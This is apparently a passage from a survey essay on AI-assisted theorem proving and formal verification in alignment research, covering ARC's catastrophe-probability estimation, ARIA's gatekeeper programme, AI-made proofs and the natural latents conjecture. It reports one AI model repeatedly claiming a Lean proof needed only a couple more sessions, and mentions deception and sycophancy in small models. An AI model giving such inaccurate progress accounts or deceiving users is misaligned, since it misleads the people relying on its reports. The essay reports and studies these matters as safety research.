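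*Competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's work, gives an example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If you don't know how the conditions are related, you can prove only that a catastrophe happens on at most one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸. You would have to try about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but you could estimate each condition's probability from about three million inputs and multiply the three estimates.

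A heuristic argument can treat the conditions as independent as long as nothing in the model's structure seems to connect them. If the second and third conditions in fact always occur together, the estimate will be too low by a factor of a million until somebody notices and raises it to 10⁻¹². A proof would never need this kind of revision, but it would first require proving that the conditions are independent.

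*ARC progress update* (2025) makes ARC's goal more concrete with the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that anything you can estimate by running a network on random inputs, you can estimate at least as well by analyzing the network's structure. The update reports progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in the talk *Low probability estimation* that in earlier experiments on rare outputs, methods that analyzed the model's internals beat naive sampling.

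A stronger result followed in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents ARC's algorithms for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The algorithms do this without running the network. They calculate statistics of the signals in each layer, such as the mean and the variance, from those of the layer before. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in ARC's experiments. ARC has also announced a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

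A network with random weights has learned nothing, so nobody can use this result to look for dangerous behavior yet. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Networks start with random weights, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result part of the "base case". The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. If that step worked, developers could estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate was small.

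Theorem provers could also help with this agenda. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists a "no-coincidence principle" among ARC's subproblems, the idea that every behavior of a network has an explanation. ARC has turned a version of it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that take 3n bits in and put 3n bits out. In a random circuit, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros will have outputs that also end in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extreme coincidence unless it had some special structure. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

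A prover could start on this conjecture today. A refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science, so a quick answer is more likely to be a proof. A proof would support ARC's view that explanations exist, but the explanation for a particular network would still have to be found.

### ARIA's £59 million test

Dickson predicted in 2024 that progress in AI would help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has since had to decide how to spend money on all three. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the work of David Dalrymple, known as davidad, the first author of the framework paper. In 2022 he sketched an "Open Agency Architecture", which draws on an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler and divides the work of a safe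 AI system among parts with separate jobs, such as modelling the world, stating what people want and finding plans that meet the specification.

The programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, proposed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in running energy networks or planning clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. It set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the specialized machine learning, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

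ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the teams. Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the skills the programme needed would arrive "by default". The £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification.

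The plan for applications changed too. It was based on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which progress had proved wrong, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can download an equally dangerous model without one. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser, and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

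Cybersecurity requires less modelling of the world because a program is already an exact object. An earlier American military project also showed that verified software could withstand sustained attack, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But the proofs took a great deal of skilled labor, and the effort rose steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI will greatly reduce that labor.

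ARIA, a well-informed buyer, decided that specialized AI for this work was no longer worth paying for. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this was a good decision, at least for finding proofs. Proofs about real systems may still be hard to produce. Ammann thinks it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network to find a certificate, such as a quantity that always falls as the grid settles down, much as a pendulum loses energy. A small trusted program can then check the certificate. ARIA is also funding software that would let many AI agents build and check proofs in parallel, on a scale that today's proof assistants weren't designed for.

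Much of the rest of the tooling money goes to the other two parts of the framework. One group of projects is developing a common language for models that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. Another is working on ways for people to write specifications with AI and find the hidden assumptions in them. Ammann expects that as verification scales up, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". Social scientists are studying how the people affected should agree on an acceptable level of risk, which must be given to the prover as an input because it can't be calculated by the prover itself.

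By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting new proposals every quarter but had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. The winning teams will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, and must state the threats and assumptions each proof covers. A separate team will then attack the software. If the attackers break a system whose proof is correct, they will have found a mistake in its model or its specification.

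## The record so far in mathematics and in alignment research

ARIA's bet that AI will make proofs easier to produce looks better since AI began to settle famous open problems in 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which proposed a simple test for whether a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would probably never have found it.

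OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how often this works. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew the three with the sign error the next day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code does not always match the paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, that the standard equations for fluids can break down in finite time. The study found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof is little evidence that the written proof is correct.

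The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of a certain function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from an easy family of zeros at the negative even numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof after months of work with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, which has 17 million lines. Williams thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in Lean (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

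*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had found problems in it with help from AI models and reported them to Vakil.

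All these problems had exact statements before any AI worked on them. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had also vetted the formal version in Mathlib, so volunteers could certify in one day a proof that nobody understood. Nobody has written a corresponding formal definition of legitimate trust between agents, or of a concept.

### What mathematicians make of the proofs

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks recent results by how well people have "digested" them. He puts first a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Second is a new Navier-Stokes result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Its general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs a proper rewrite. He ranks the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last.

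In a Mastodon thread on September 3, Tao (2026) explained why digestion matters. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so solving the Navier-Stokes problem would not change weather forecasting much. Tao had hoped that AI tools would help solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress. By September, a solution generated mainly by AI looked increasingly likely, and he feared that it would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. OpenAI released its solution later that month.

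Readable proofs matter more for some alignment research than for the rest. An engineer who wants a guarantee about a power grid needs the theorem to be true and can accept an unreadable proof. Researchers in agent foundations are looking for understanding, so an unreadable proof gives them only part of what they want.

Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog, has been surprised by how well AI now proves things, and says in a preface that such a post would have been hard to believe in 2024. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are alarmed by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, and think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.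 One reason to share their worry is that everyone who later uses a formal library has to build on its definitions.

In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy envisioned a general reasoning AI built around autoformalization. It would propose formal versions of written mathematics, keep those whose proofs a verifier accepted, and then check that they still meant the same as the original. Much of this has now happened. Lean's timeline for March 2026 includes a formal proof by an AI system called Gauss about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. Checking that formal statements match the original meaning is still the weak part. AI has a good claim to be a superhuman mathematician if that means proving stated theorems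 beyond anyone else's reach, but a much weaker claim if the job includes deciding what to define.

### The natural latents conjecture

Agent foundations also has an example of a proof that delayed research. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what properties an AI's internal concepts would need for people to translate them faithfully into human concepts. Their theory is about latents, quantities that nobody observes directly but that help explain what people do observe.

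Suppose you roll a biased die 500 times, then another 500 times. Once you know the bias, seeing the first set of rolls doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias well from either set alone. A latent variable with both properties is called a natural latent. Two people who each saw a different set would estimate the bias at roughly the same value, so natural latents are good candidates for concepts that different minds could share.

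The bias is a "stochastic" natural latent because the rolls don't fully determine it. For example, 500 rolls are too few to work out its tenth decimal place. A "deterministic" natural latent can be worked out almost exactly from either set. Rounding the bias makes it easier to work out, but the rounded number explains less of the connection between the two sets. The conjecture is that wherever there is an approximate stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

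To make this exact, let X and Y be the two sets of observations and Λ the latent. The total errors are

stochastic: I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)

deterministic: I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y).

I(X;Y|Λ) measures how much information X and Y share once you know Λ, and H(Λ|X) measures how uncertain you are about Λ once you know X. In the form Lorell eventually proved, the conjecture is that there is a single constant C such that, for every X and Y with finitely many values, the smallest deterministic error is at most C times the smallest stochastic error.

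In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They also worked on the problem themselves, and in August they announced that they had solved it. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they say that the problem had "bottlenecked" them and that they had spent most of those four months on it. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to rest on the result. They say they found the key step by playing around with the algebra.

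Their proof began by replacing the latent with a new one, sampled using only one of the two observations. An earlier result of theirs was supposed to show that this added only limited error. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof for practice and to try to improve its constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. With Lorell's help, they then showed that the error from one step could be arbitrarily large. They also found a bug in the software they were using to check their counterexamples.

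Nobody managed to repair the proof. Harwood and Gillen almost proved the conjecture for two correlated fair coin flips, where the constant is about 1.82, and their computer searches found no case that required a larger constant. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might resolve the conjecture "in the next year or two".

Finding a proof took seven months. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) announced a Lean proof on August 11, after about a month of experimenting with frontier language models. Before that month, AI had played only a small part. Someone interested in the bounty had tried Gemini without success, and a conversation with a language model had helped Wentworth and Lorell prove one lemma while they were attempting a repair.

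The new proof gave C = 1771, compared with 9 in the flawed one. Other people used their own AI models to lower the constant to 698 and then 96. One of them also found that the constant must be at least 1.948.

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it unsuitable "for even impolite human company", and had not gone over its internals carefully. When a commenter asked why the problem was so hard, Lorell had no idea but hoped a simpler proof would provide some insight. Anyone can still be confident the theorem is true. Another researcher had already formalized the conjecture by hand, and with a little connecting code Lorell's files proved that version too, so this researcher didn't have to trust an AI's reading of the problem.

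Not every attempt went well. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Fable and got a claim of a similar result. The researcher asked for a Lean version and gave up after a week of replies that it needed only a couple more sessions. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend Lorell's theorem to any number of observations. The contributor read the formal statements and was satisfied, but then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of natural latent than the intended one. This was another example of the specification gap, and a careful person's check had initially missed it. A later version of the theorem covers both kinds.

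AI also helped to choose what to prove, as the optimists of 2024 had hoped. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains at least as much of the connection between X and Y as the stochastic one does. A commenter asked Claude Opus 5 about it, and Claude found a counterexample. In it, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a noisy copy of X. A stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise reveals nothing. It explains a little of the connection and has a tiny error on the other two conditions. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only some of the time, so it either explains none of the connection or has at least 100 times as much error on those conditions. Claude also suggested a modified statement that avoids the problem. The contributor agreed that the original version was false and was already looking at a weaker one.

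The case is good evidence that finding proofs can be a real obstacle in alignment theory. Two researchers spent most of four months on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI then helped one of them find a correct one in about a month. Mechanical checking would have helped even without a better prover, because Lean could not have accepted the false step. But a prover could work on the conjecture only because people had already defined natural latents. The contributor who proposed the stronger theorem also doesn't think the problem is particularly important compared with much of the other work on natural abstractions, the broader research programme that includes natural latents.

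### AI in agent foundations and nearby fields

Lorell's research partner gives a less encouraging account of everyday work with AI in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). Lorell tries to give a language model a task about once a day. The models are good at finding known facts, can sometimes combine a few of them into a proof, and have greatly sped up the pair's coding. The partner found them "almost always useless" on anything novel. When someone asked whether Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different, the partner said it was still unclear.

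Beyond natural latents, very few AI-made theorems in agent foundations are public, but nearby fields have more. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 research papers on subjects such as auctions, matching and voting, which AI has translated into Lean. Garg wrote 14 of the papers. Translating a paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Errors are most common in the translation of statements, so every paper has a short file of only its definitions and theorems. A person can check this file without reading the proofs, which may run to more than 100,000 lines.

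Another team is building a library with the same name, but has human experts write the main definitions and uses AI for the proofs. This approach is slower but lets the team state open problems exactly. It is probably the better model for agent foundations, where most of the difficulty is in the definitions.

In learning theory, *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on nine subproblems drawn from the open problems of a 2026 conference. After a failed attempt, the system determines whether the problem is in a step of the proof, its overall plan or the statement itself. It changes the statement only in the last case, and records how the new version differs from the old. For two subproblems, it produced theorems that matched the full question. For the other seven, it produced special cases, results about restricted methods, or theorems with extra assumptions. The proofs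 are in prose and were checked by AI reviewers, so they are less certain than Lean proofs would be.

Revising a statement is part of a theorist's job, so this system does some of what critics say provers leave out. But it starts with a question that a person has already asked and falls back to a less ambitious version, which is easier than finding the question. Zhang and colleagues also describe a project that used AI to help formalize standard results in statistical learning theory. The project exposed hidden assumptions and missing steps in the usual presentations. Agent foundations could benefit from similar formalization, since few people check its proofs as patiently as Harwood and Gillen did.

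### Can AI do alignment research?

In the most successful experiment so far, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The experiment, from August 2026, involved no theorem proving. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because each failure came with a measurement, the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked, roughly as a prover can when a kernel checks its proofs.

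Judging ideas without such a measurement is much harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. AI's progress in mathematics does not seem to have produced a similar improvement in this kind of judgment.

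Neither experiment tested whether AI can invent concepts. Chen's agents started with a failure and a way to measure it, and the models in *TASTE* started with two finished proposals. A test closer to agent foundations would give an AI Wentworth and Lorell's original question, about translating between the concepts of different minds, without telling it what a natural latent is. The researchers would then have to judge whether the AI's concepts were any good, because a kernel can only check proofs.
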